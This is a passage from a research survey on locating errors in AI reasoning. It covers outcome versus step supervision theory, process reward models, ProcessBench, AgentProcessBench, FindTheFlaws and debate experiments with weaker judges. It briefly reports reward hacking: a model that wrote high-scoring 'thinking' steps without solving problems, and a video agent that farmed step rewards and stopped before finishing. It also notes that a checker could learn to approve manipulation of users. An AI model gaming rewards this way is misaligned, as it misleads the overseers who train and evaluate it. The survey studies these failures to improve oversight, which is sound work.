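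The result partly extends to a learner that collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning from totals takes only about h times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, if some body of data could cover every policy under consideration. But a fault can be hard to learn about from totals even in very short work. They also constructed two-step tasks, with a reward described by d numbers, where a learner given step rewards can succeed in a number of attempts that grows as d², but one given only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

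### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final results it takes to tell whether one step was good or bad when everything after it works the same way. Later steps can repair a bad start or spoil a good one, so the two cases grow more alike as the work continues. Let D measure how different they are immediately after the step, and let η be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. After k later steps, the difference between the results is at most

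ηᵏ × D

and telling the cases apart, with error rates for the two cases that add up to at most ε, takes at least

(1 − ε)² / (ηᵏ × D)

results. If η is below 1, this number grows exponentially with k.

For example, suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 10 percent chance of switching it from one to the other. The attempt succeeds if it ends on track. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64.

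| Later steps | Success after a good step | Success after a bad step | Results needed to tell, with 95 percent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 44.6% | about 230 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 49.4% | about 20,000 |
| 30 | 50.06% | 49.94% | about 1.8 million |

Turning the formula round gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of results can still be informative:

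k ≤ ln(nD/(1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η)

With a million results and D = 0.1, the horizon is about 109 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7, ignoring the small correction for ε. In a language model, η depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Emadi argues that a higher temperature generally makes the signal fade faster.

Running more attempts in parallel helps only logarithmically. With η at 0.9, doubling the number of independent attempts extends the horizon by 6.6 steps, however many attempts there were before. Attempts at the same problem also tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two is ρ, then W attempts are worth only

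W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are worth about 5. When Emadi had a language model solve grade-school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth about 2.

That ceiling matters for learning across many problems, because attempts at one problem share its difficulty. It probably matters less to an overseer who investigates one run by returning to a fixed point and continuing from there many times. Continuations from the same point with fresh random choices are independent, so the overseer can estimate the chance of success from that point to any precision by running enough of them. For an early step, this may still take an enormous number of continuations.

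Checking the work partway through is much more effective. In the example with 30 later steps, a reliable check after 15 of them reduces the number of observations needed from 1.8 million to about 2,200. Emadi proved that when the signal fades at the same rate throughout, a fixed number of checks should be evenly spaced, because the step furthest from the next check is the hardest to judge. Overseers may therefore not need a label for every step.

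### Where the two theorems part

Emadi attributes the disagreement to data coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that C is bounded, while Emadi argues that it grows exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. Emadi is right if the situation at each step includes all the text written so far. A long text almost never recurs word for word, so covering its last step means covering the whole attempt. In the coin-tossing example, this raises C from 2 to about a billion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models when each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text.

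Coverage doesn't explain everything, because the signal also fades in the example of the table, where both conditions are common at every late step and coverage is good. The results differ there because Emadi's lower bound applies to tests that use only final results, while the learner in Jia and colleagues' theorem also has the recorded steps.

If the learner can tell from the record whether an attempt is on track, it can compare neighbouring steps and find that nine in ten attempts stay on track from one step to the next. It can also learn from the last step that attempts succeed if they end on track. From these facts, it can work out that a good early step is better than a bad one without detecting the difference of 0.12 percentage points in the results. A few hundred attempts would probably be plenty.

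The difference between a sum of step rewards and a pass or fail is less important. If the situation records whether an error has already occurred, the reward can be zero until the last step and then 1 for an attempt with no errors, which fits Jia and colleagues' formula. But a person or model has to recognise the error, and also has to notice when two differently worded arguments have reached the same point. So in written reasoning, the assumption that lets a learner do without step labels may require much of the judgement needed to make them.

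*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap for training a verifier, a model that checks each step. A verifier trained only on final results has to search among n possible locations for the error, so it needs about n/ln n times as many labelled examples as one trained on step labels. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This gap depends on the steps not being redundant. Where developers can't verify that they aren't, the thesis treats final results as equally efficient.

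### Counting valid steps or requiring all of them

Developers who have step labels must decide how to combine them. They can add the labels, which rewards the number of valid steps, or multiply them, which rewards an attempt only if every step is valid. If an attempt has 30 independent steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being valid, an average of 27 steps will be valid, which looks good, but the probability that all 30 are valid is 0.042.

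Emadi argues that the sum optimises the wrong quantity when one error invalidates the result. In this simple example it would do no harm, because making each step more reliable raises both measures. The two measures conflict when developers must choose between different patterns of error. Suppose another system gets all 30 steps right in half of its attempts and only 20 right in the other half. It averages 25 correct steps, so a reward for valid steps favours the first system, although the second succeeds about twelve times as often.

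The product has the opposite weakness of giving a poor system very little to learn from. Making one of the 30 steps perfect raises the success rate only from 4.2 to 4.7 percent, although making all of them perfect would raise it to 100. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proved a related result for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network already knew each operation and had to learn to chain them. Rewards for final answers taught it short chains, but beyond a critical length the training signal at the start was exponentially weak. Training with feedback on intermediate results could get past that length.

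Final answers alone could also work if the training problems ranged smoothly from short to long. Success on short chains made slightly longer ones learnable, so training time grew only polynomially. Large jumps in length led to long periods without progress. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) similarly proved that rewarding only final answers can teach a transformer to follow a chain of links step by step, but only with the right training data.

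The difficulty seems to come more from the rarity of success than from the delay in feedback. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) solves a model of an agent that learns to reach a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of movements before the reward. The delay only adds a later phase, in which the agent can already hit the target and learns to straighten its path. In that model, one movement can make up for another. But when every step must be valid, adding steps also makes success rarer, so long tasks have both rare success and delayed feedback.

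Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually shifting the weight to the product as the system improves. *Stop Summation* (2025) gives some experimental support for moving away from the sum. It reports a model that learned to write only high-scoring "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. Scoring each solution mainly by its worst step avoided this, and in an example from training, this scoring discouraged the first incorrect step most strongly.

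*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent rewarded for both its steps and its outcomes. With a fixed weight on the step reward, that reward kept rising late in training while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before finishing the edit. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training largely fixed the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three of the four task types, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. On the fourth, it improved by 0.141, compared with 0.050.

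No way of combining the labels helps if the labels are wrong. Emadi used an automatic arithmetic check to label the steps in 50 solutions by a language model. Eight solutions had a wrong answer even though at least 80 percent of their steps had passed. Emadi uses these to illustrate the problem with summing the labels, but six of the eight had passed on every step, so multiplying them would not have ruled those six out either. The check could not detect mistakes in setting up the problem or in reading off the final answer.

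### Improving a system and explaining a failure

A learner needs to identify which policy does better on average, and it can often do so without information about why. Suppose one delivery route passes through a warehouse and then over a bridge, and always takes an hour longer than the motorway. The total times are enough to choose the motorway, but not to tell whether the warehouse or the bridge causes the delay, because every delivery that uses one also uses the other. An overseer deciding which to repair needs to time the two separately or send some deliveries through only one.

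Jia and colleagues' theorem holds even when the faulty step is unknown. It guarantees the average total reward of policies that the data cover, so two step rewards can both be wrong if their errors always cancel. The theorem is therefore good evidence that developers can sometimes improve a system without attribution, but it isn't evidence that outcome supervision provides attribution.

Emadi's theorem is about attribution, and it shows less about improvement than it might seem to. If a bad early step changes the success rate by only 0.12 percentage points, the learner loses little by not fixing it. The step may matter more later, when the rest of the work is reliable enough not to obscure its effect, but the effect is then also easier to detect. The exception is a task where many small improvements are worth far more together than separately, as when all 30 steps must be valid.

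A step with a small average effect may still have been decisive in the run that failed, so an overseer can't safely ignore it. The overseer can measure the step's effect in that run more directly by re-running steps, as Shah's method does. Suppose the system succeeds 60 percent of the time from a certain point, but only 20 percent of the time after taking a particular next step. The step's advantage, the change in expected reward that it causes, is −0.4. Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can use accurate advantages as step rewards and still arrive at the best policy. Using the success rate after each step instead can lead to a worse policy, because it rewards the system repeatedly for prospects it already had.

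Advantages are more useful for repairing a system than for identifying which step was wrong. An invalid step that the system nearly always corrects has an advantage close to zero, and a valid step can have a negative advantage if it leads to work that the system does badly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about automatic step labels: being able to reach the right answer from a step doesn't show that the step is correct.

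They also found that a model can learn to attribute errors to steps when it is trained only on outcomes. Their checker is a language model that reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but checking the steps helps the model predict, so its step labels improve too. In mathematics, it was better at finding the first wrong step than every trained process reward model in their comparison.

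Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much information the checker's reasoning must contain about the validity of the steps. The bound is the uncertainty about the outcome before the checker reasons, minus one term for the checker's mistakes and another for any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the validity of every step were known. If the outcome is equally likely to be right or wrong, the checker errs 10 percent of the time and the validity of the steps fully determines the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. Identifying one location among 30 equally likely ones takes 4.9 bits. A checker could satisfy the bound by recognising that some step is wrong without knowing which.

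The proof therefore doesn't explain why the checker finds the right step. A likely reason is that the language model had already learned much about what valid mathematics looks like, and the training taught it to use that knowledge. Gains were smaller on records of agents using tools, perhaps because success there depends less on whether each step is valid.

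## Experiments on finding the wrong step in written reasoning

Researchers were comparing step labels with final answers on school mathematics four years before Fan and colleagues trained a checker on outcomes alone. They mostly wanted better answers, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about attribution. Large direct tests, in which a model has to name the first wrong step, followed at the end of 2024.

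### Step labels against final answers

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to measure how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. They called the second measure trace error. In one of their examples, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The model finds that he uses 6 masks a day, writes "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reaches the correct total of 12 for two days.

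A model that learned from final answers got 23.5 percent of the problems wrong, and one that learned to imitate full human solutions got 22.3 percent wrong. An overseer who saw only the answers would have thought the two models about equally good. Their trace error rates, which measure mistakes in the written reasoning, differed much more, at 19.8 and 11.4 percent. These trace figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure falls to 7.9 percent if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 31.7 percent if one is enough.

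Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a set of competition problems, and used a stronger model and far more labels, which they published as PRM800K. Their process reward model scored a large pool of solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same method was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

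Process supervision gave better final answers than outcome supervision for Lightman and colleagues but not for Uesato and colleagues, who had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues think the number of labels explains the difference. In their experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and it did better as the number of labels increased.

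### How a process reward model works

The labels depend on what people count as a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first step that either contained incorrect information or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The second criterion resembles the point of no return, while the first also covers false statements that do no harm.

Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the right final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. For labelling, the researchers looked for solutions that the current reward model scored highly but whose final answer was wrong, since the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller simulation, a label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 ordinary labels.

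A process reward model is a language model that reads a problem and a solution up to the end of some step, and predicts the label a person would give that step. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the label the person actually gave. The trained model can then estimate the probability that each step is correct.

Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to compare whole solutions. Developers need a cut-off to locate an error. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step whose probability of being valid falls below 0.5, and declares the solution sound if no step does.

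A model can rank solutions well without finding the wrong step. If a solution has 30 steps and each gets a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.21, so the solution ranks low even though no step is near the cut-off. A model that always assigned the low probability one step too late could also rank solutions well, but it would never identify the step that contains the error. The 78.2 percent is therefore only indirect evidence that the model finds the wrong step.

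### What sampled labels measure

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which needs only an answer key. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it many times. The label is then:

continuations that reach the right answer / continuations sampled

If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. This label estimates how likely the model that wrote the continuations is to succeed from that point. Like an advantage, it doesn't show whether the step is correct, since the model may repair a wrong step or fail after a valid one. If a weaker model writes the continuations, the same step gets a lower label.

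### ProcessBench and the current scores

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a checker can find the wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, all written by open language models, to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level. The checker must identify the earliest wrong step or judge the whole solution sound. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568 to 208, but then relies on the false rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). A checker gets credit only for identifying the step that uses this rule.

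The score combines E, the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the right step, and C, the share of sound solutions that it passes:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

A checker that passes every solution accepts all the sound ones (C = 100 percent) but locates no errors (E = 0), so it scores 0. A checker that locates 60 percent of the errors and passes 90 percent of the sound solutions scores 72.

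Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps count as wrong. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong numbers. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on frontier models' unedited answers to recent Olympiad problems, is stricter and counts every step derived from a mistake as wrong. A checker can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other, even if it is equally good at finding the first error in both cases.

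People find this task difficult too. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics examine each solution using a reference solution, and added up to two more annotators until three agreed. They discarded about 30 percent of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, so the test probably underrepresents errors that are hard to locate. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8 percent of the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

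The first wrong step is also not always a decisive error, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5 percent of those for GSM8K and 51.8 percent of those for Omni-MATH had a wrong step. Across the whole test, nearly a quarter of the flawed solutions reached the right answer. In the others, the first wrong step is usually decisive, since correct reasoning from there on would have led to the right answer.

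Checkers trained for this task have improved a great deal since 2024, when the best one that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 56.5. Fan and colleagues compared these checkers, among others:

| Checker | What it learned step-checking from | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd labels | sampled continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K labels | people's step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
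| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | sampled continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | no special training | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | no special training | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Fan and colleagues' checker | final verdicts only | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | no special training | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkers are the most informative pair because they share a base model and differ mainly in their labels. They score similarly on grade-school problems, but the one trained on sampled labels fails almost completely on Omni-MATH. We would expect this if sampled labels measure eventual success, since wrong steps lead to right answers much more often on hard problems.

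The best score, 87.9, still belongs to o1-mini, a reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably score higher.

### Learning to locate errors from final verdicts

Uesato and colleagues saw early signs that a model could learn to check reasoning steps without step labels. They trained a reward model to predict only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a valid step than to work out the answer.

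Fan and colleagues based a training method on this side effect. Their checker writes several separate reviews of the same solution. Each review gets a reward of 1 if its final verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and training makes reviews that score above the group's average more likely. If two reviews out of eight reach the right verdict, the average is 0.25, so each of those two gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Every word of a review gets the same number, including step labels that nobody has checked. With 3,200 solutions, one small model's ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, and another's rose from 63.8 to 77.7.

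Two controls on the model that started at 63.8 help explain the gain. When Fan and colleagues trained it to solve problems instead of reviewing them, it scored 62.8, so skill at mathematics doesn't explain the improvement. When they had it give labels without writing its reasoning first, training added only 0.7 points, so the learning seems to happen in the written review.

The method can also teach a model to detect errors without teaching it to locate them. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, quickly got better at the final verdict on whether a solution was correct, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without working out where. Developers who tracked only verdict accuracy would have missed the decline.

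Two annotators also read the reviews that the checker that scored 77.7 points wrote for 60 solutions. The checker located the first error correctly in 47 solutions and explained it accurately in 38 of those, so an overseer would have received both the correct location and an accurate explanation for 63 percent of the solutions.

### Where an error shows and where it began

Checkers also go wrong by blaming a real mistake that is only a consequence of an earlier one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's explanation of how a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes lost his insulin-producing cells. In step 2, the model commits to a cause without support. In steps 3 and 4, it adds plausible facts about genes and immune cells. In step 5, it mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", an obvious mistake because furosemide is a drug and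 beta cells make insulin. A checker that worked forward through the explanation blamed step 5, although the error began at step 2.

Such a checker asks whether each step follows from what came before. Wang and colleagues also ask whether it supports what comes next, which gives two different places to raise the alarm:

first rejected step = min { i : step i does not follow from the earlier steps }

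first exposed step = min { i : step i does not follow from the earlier steps, or does not support step i + 1 }

The exposed step can't come later than the rejected one, because anything that triggers a rejection also counts as exposure. Wang and colleagues proved that the exposed step sometimes comes earlier, and that no rule can always find it by looking only backwards.

These proofs concern whether a step gets exposed. The exposed step may not be where the error began, and it may not be a mistake at all. In a sound argument, step 3 may follow from step 1 without depending on step 2, and this would be flagged in the same way.

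Their method, PRO, therefore treats the alarm as a starting point. It selects up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. A language model then uses this evidence to choose the most likely origin. This resembles the counterfactual test for a decisive error but takes less compute, because it repairs a step without re-running everything after it.

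PRO's last stage, the final choice among suspected steps, matters most. Noticing more inconsistencies only helped when the method also traced them back to their source. On GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, PRO located 68.1 percent of the errors with one model. Without the last stage it located 44.9 percent, which was worse than the 56.3 percent for a version with none of PRO's additions.

The distance between where an error is made and where it becomes visible seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the calculation in a number puzzle with planted errors. A forward-only method scored 99.4 percent at depth 2 and 46.6 percent at depth 8, while PRO scored 98.4 and 56.5 percent. On 450 medical explanations, half of them with a planted error, PRO found the planted step in 27 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 34 percent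 for the forward-only method. PRO also raised more false alarms. With one model, it passed 72.4 percent of the sound explanations, compared with 80.4 percent for the forward-only method.

Later steps can also show that a step that looked wrong was right. A checker that hasn't read them may mark an odd-looking but necessary detour as the first error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, found that their checker put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6 percent of cases when it couldn't see later steps, and in 15.7 percent when it could. An overseer investigating a finished solution already has the later steps, but a developer who wants to score steps while a model is still working must first have the model write a complete ending for each candidate step.

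### When agents fail by omission

An agent's run contains actions as well as reasoning, and some actions, such as deleting a file, can't be undone. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that search the web, use software tools or serve customers. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference. The 0 label allows for exploration, which agents often have to do, such as trying a web address that unexpectedly returns an error page.

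After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1 percent of the steps.

In failed runs, 32 to 65 percent of steps were labeled wrong (−1), depending on the type of task. AgentProcessBench concludes that failures come from an accumulation of mistakes rather than a single one. The labels don't really support this, because one early error can cause a whole chain of later steps to be labeled −1. To count separate mistakes, someone would have to count the chains.

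The benchmark measures attribution by how often a checker finds the first error. Fan and colleagues trained three models on final verdicts, and all three improved on this measure, but only by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The best of them averaged 49.1 percent. The gains were also uneven, with one model improving by 17.2 points on web research but getting 3.2 points worse on questions that require combining facts from several articles. On a different set of agent runs, the larger version of GPRM found the earliest wrong step 54 percent of the time, and both the step and the faulty module 39 percent of the time.

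Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to how agents fail. An agent may skip an action, gather too little evidence or explore without making progress, and none of these has to involve a clearly invalid step. Suppose an agent finds a supplier, compares prices and places an order, but never checks the delivery date, and the goods arrive too late. It is hard to say which step was wrong, because each action was reasonable and checking the date at any point before the order would have prevented the failure.

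Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because each step is supposed to follow from earlier ones. If a necessary condition is missing, the step is unsupported, and ProcessBench counts that as an error in the step. An agent's omission can be just as visible when a later action depends on the missing one. In one AgentProcessBench run, the agent accepts a customer's claim without looking it up, and the checker can point to the step where it does so. When no later action clearly depends on the missing one, the choice of first wrong step may have to be somewhat arbitrary.

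The explanation is plausible, but Fan and colleagues did not sort the failures by type, so it is unknown what share of them omission caused. According to the AgentProcessBench paper, the task is also hard because models are biased towards calling steps correct and have trouble telling harmless exploration from error.

### What mathematics leaves out

High accuracy is possible outside mathematics when the checker has a clear standard to apply. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CausalOPD*, tested a checker on reasoning about ventilation-system faults, respiratory illness and insider-trading cases. It correctly identified the first wrong step in 96.9 to 98.5 percent of the flawed chains of reasoning. But it was given the right conclusion and explicit rules for each field, and the model under review had to state its evidence, rule and decision separately at every step. The checker could also call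 a step unresolved when the rules didn't settle it.

PRO had no such rules or answers and found at most 42 percent of the planted medical errors. The two studies used different cases, which may explain some of the gap, but much of the difficulty is probably in knowing what a correct step would look like. An overseer investigating an unfamiliar failure may have neither the rules nor the right answer.

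Steps and outcomes are also unusually closely linked in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step usually makes the right answer harder to reach, whereas manipulating a user may raise the satisfaction score the user reports. A checker that learns from outcomes might then learn to approve of the manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that nobody knew how far its results would carry over to other subjects.

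All these tests ask only whether the written steps are sound, and not whether the model really reached its answer through them.

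## Experiments on whether judges reject answers for the right reason

A judge who rejects a wrong answer may still misunderstand what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticized experiments on debate and similar protocols for mostly scoring the verdict and focusing far less on whether the judge had found the real flaw. They published five datasets that researchers can use to score both.

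### Verdicts and reasons scored separately

Modified TheoremQA has 95 expert solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science and finance. A model planted an error in each solution, and the researchers reviewed the results. GPQA Diamond Plus uses 191 graduate-level science questions. Experts, most with doctorates, reworked its flawed solutions so that they might fool a non-expert with internet access. Adversarial MedQA has clinicians' comments on a model's answers to 319 medical exam questions, most of which the model got wrong. Python650 has 648 programming problems, each with a working or faulty program and AI-written arguments about whether it works. CELS has 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' comments on every sentence.

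Recchia and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model had to decide whether a solution was sound and describe any errors, and another model compared its description with an expert's. These are some of the results:

| Material | Reviewer | Flawed items rejected | Real flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% |
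| Modified TheoremQA | o3-mini | 98.9% | 74.7% |
| Adversarial MedQA | o3-mini | 78.1% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial MedQA | a clinician working alone | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| Lojban sentences | o3-mini | 90.3% | 71.5% |
| Lojban sentences | one expert | 86.7% | 86.7% |

On the GPQA questions, o3-mini must have rejected at least 34 percent of the flawed solutions without naming the real error. It also rejected 44.5 percent of the sound solutions, so some of its correct rejections probably came from a general tendency to reject solutions. Current models would probably do better at both judging solutions and identifying errors, but a score on one task doesn't measure performance on the other.

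Part of the gap comes from uncertainty about which error is the real one. When a model was given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, the first error it identified matched the experts' choice in 92.6 percent of TheoremQA solutions but only 73.8 percent of GPQA solutions. Clinicians disagreed with one another a good deal. The Lojban expert, who reviewed a smaller sample of sentences, identified the real flaw far more reliably than any model.

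Reviewers also have trouble noticing when someone else's correct verdict rests on bad reasoning. Annotators found problems in 323 of 648 AI-written arguments that reached the right verdict on a program. When Recchia and colleagues tested reviewers on arguments of this kind, human programmers identified the problem another annotator had described in 26.4 percent of cases, and the best model did so in 23.6 percent. The low agreement between people suggests they often differed over what counted as a problem.

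An AI can even mention the faulty line in its argument and still miss the fault. One program should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before it. If two of the three are equally tall, it prints only two numbers. In its argument about this program, an AI mentioned the skip, called it unnecessary and concluded that the program worked.

### Whether judges check the critic's objection

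*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines how judges use objections. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

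The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored verdicts on right and wrong answers separately and averaged the two scores, so a judge could not do well by accepting everything. They also had Claude Opus read a selection of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code, or had only repeated what the debaters said.

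| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
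| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the judges that kept checking. It made no statistically significant difference to gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, which checked less when a critic was present. The result for gpt-oss-20B matters most for attribution, because the model's verdicts were about as good with a critic as without one but rested much more often on what the debaters had told it. Verdict scores alone would not show this change. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 82 to 31 percent is too large to be explained by the small sample.

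Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings that did not benefit, so the experiment can't show which condition mattered more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge working without a critic did better than it had with the original prompt.

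Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3 percent of its verdicts under consultancy and 8.3 percent under debate. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later exchanges rarely changed a verdict. But Claude marked 30 to 75 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, meaning that the judge had not justified them.

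### Two faulty programs

One of the successful debates was about a program for constructing trees. The problem gives a number of nodes, n, and a total, s. The program must build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The root's subtree therefore has size n, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size at least 1, so the smallest possible total is:

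n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposer's program rules out only totals below n, the number of nodes. Given three nodes and a total of 3, it reports that a tree exists, although the smallest possible total is 5.

Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and one trivial case, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the lower bound was wrong. The judge worked out the bound itself, tried a case with three nodes and a total of 3, and rejected the program. The objection let the judge settle one question in a few lines instead of having to assess the whole program.

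The bound was a real flaw, but the published program also numbers parent nodes one too high. When asked for three nodes and a total of 6, which requires a simple chain, it makes node 3 its own parent. When working without the critic, the judge had listed the numbering of parents among the checks that the program passed, and the objection about the bound did not correct that mistake. A developer who fixed only the flaw named in the debate would still have a faulty program.

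In the other case, the critic named a flaw and the judge accepted the program anyway. The program must find the smallest number of grid points to block so that no path of horizontal and vertical steps leads from a point within distance n of the origin to a point outside that distance. For n = 0, the answer is 1, the origin itself. The program starts with m = 1, doubles m until it is at least n, and prints 4m, so for n = 0 it prints 4.

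The critic correctly objected that the program fails at n = 0, though it predicted that the output would be 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, then wrote a table in which the program printed 1 under a special rule for n = 0, which the program does not contain. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues describe this program as correct for every n from 1 upwards, but it also fails at n = 4, where it prints 16. Each of the twenty points just inside the edge of that circle can be paired with a different neighbour outside it. Separating all the pairs requires blocking at least one point in each, so the answer is 20. The critic therefore missed a broader fault, but this wrong verdict is clearly a judge error, because the critic's objection was enough to reject the program and one run with n = 0 would have confirmed the objection.

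Critics and judges also invented flaws. One critic traced a correct program, left out a line that updates a counter and arrived at the wrong output. It repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. In another debate, the proposer and critic both correctly defended a program, but the judge rejected it for corrupting a list. The line above the one the judge cited prevents that. Critics objected to correct answers in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of the programming debates and 0.8 to 1.7 percent of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think it is easy to make a false trace plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program.

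### When the answer key misleads

Mathematics problems with a single final answer turned out to be a poor test of whether judges reject answers for good reasons. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that models in pilot debates often wrote nonsensical steps but still gave correct answers. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and the same thing happened. They concluded that the written steps did not show how the models had reached their answers.

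When a judge must rule only on the final answer, rejecting a solution because the critic found a real error in one step counts as a judge error if the answer happens to be right. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted an unproved claim on which the whole solution depended, and the scoring counted its agreement as correct. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the parts of a solution against a rubric instead.

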